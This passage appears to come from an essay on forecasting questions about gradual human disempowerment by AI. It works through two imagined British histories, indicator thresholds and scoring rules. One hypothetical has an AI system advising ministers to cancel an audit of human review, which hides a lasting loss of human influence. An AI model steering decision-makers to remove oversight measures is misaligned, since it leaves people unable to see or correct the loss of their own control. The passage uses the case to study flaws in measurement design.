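The rule requires two of the three indicators because none is good enough alone. The V-Dem index could stay high in a country with fair elections and powerless ministers. Wages and V-Dem scores go back far enough to provide a baseline from before the recent growth of AI, but nobody has run the audit yet, so it would miss any influence that people lose before 2028. The three-year average is a compromise that softens the effect of one bad year but still allows a first answer within six months of the end of 2035.

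Forecasters would get a first score in 2036, from whether the crossing had happened. The council's probability would wait ten years for its score.

### Two imagined histories

In both histories, wages fall by 3% of their baseline each year after 2025, and human review falls by 5% of its baseline each year after 2028. The two histories look the same until the council holds its drill. In one, staff manage 15% of their normal work without AI, and the council gives an 85% probability that the loss will last. In the other, staff manage 60%, and the council puts that probability at 40%.

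In the second history, a new government then retrains officials and restricts what AI may decide. Wages and human review rise back above their limits in 2040, six years after the middle of the first averaging period. In the first history, they keep falling for several years and never recover.

| Indicator (baseline = 100, limit = 75) | Both histories, 2033–2035 | Permanent loss, 2043–2045 | Reversed loss, 2043–2045 |
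|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 73 | 60 | 85 |
| Democracy | 97 | 95 | 97 |
| Human review | 70 | 40 | 90 |

With complete data, the rule correctly classifies Britain's crossing of the limits as "lasting" in the first history and "temporary" in the second. A common way to score the council is to square the difference between the probability it gave to "lasting" and the result, which counts as 1 for "lasting" and 0 for "temporary". Lower scores are better. The council scores 0.02 in the first history and 0.16 in the second, both better than the 0.25 it would get for always giving 50%.

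Suppose that in the permanent history, an AI system advises ministers that the audit wastes money, and they cancel it in 2041. The two remaining sources must then both meet the limit. Wages do, but the democracy index doesn't, because it is still at 95 with elections taking place on schedule. The final answer becomes "temporary", although people never regained their influence. The council's score for a correct judgment rises from 0.02 to 0.72.

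Counting a cancelled audit as past its limit would fix this case, but it could produce a false "lasting" if a healthy government cancelled the audit to save money while the wage share was low. Missing data is a milder problem for the climate questions, because losing a satellite doesn't depend on how warm the planet is, whereas the loss of influence can itself cause the loss of the audit data. Paying for the audit in advance from abroad would help, but the agencies would still have to let the auditors in.

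The reversed history shows that the question can also miss a temporary handover. If the same six-year handover had lasted from 2036 to 2042, neither averaging period would have included it, and the question would have resolved as no. Checking the limits every year would catch it but create more chances for a false alarm. Calling the handover "temporary" also leaves out what happened in the meantime, such as wrong visa decisions that split up families.

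Even with every source intact, the rule can give the wrong answer. If human review fell to 40 while wages and democracy stayed near 100, only one limit would be crossed and the answer would be no. A military coup followed by wage controls could produce a yes without any AI. A forecaster's probability would therefore have to include the chance of a coup and leave out some of the futures that Kulveit and colleagues fear most.
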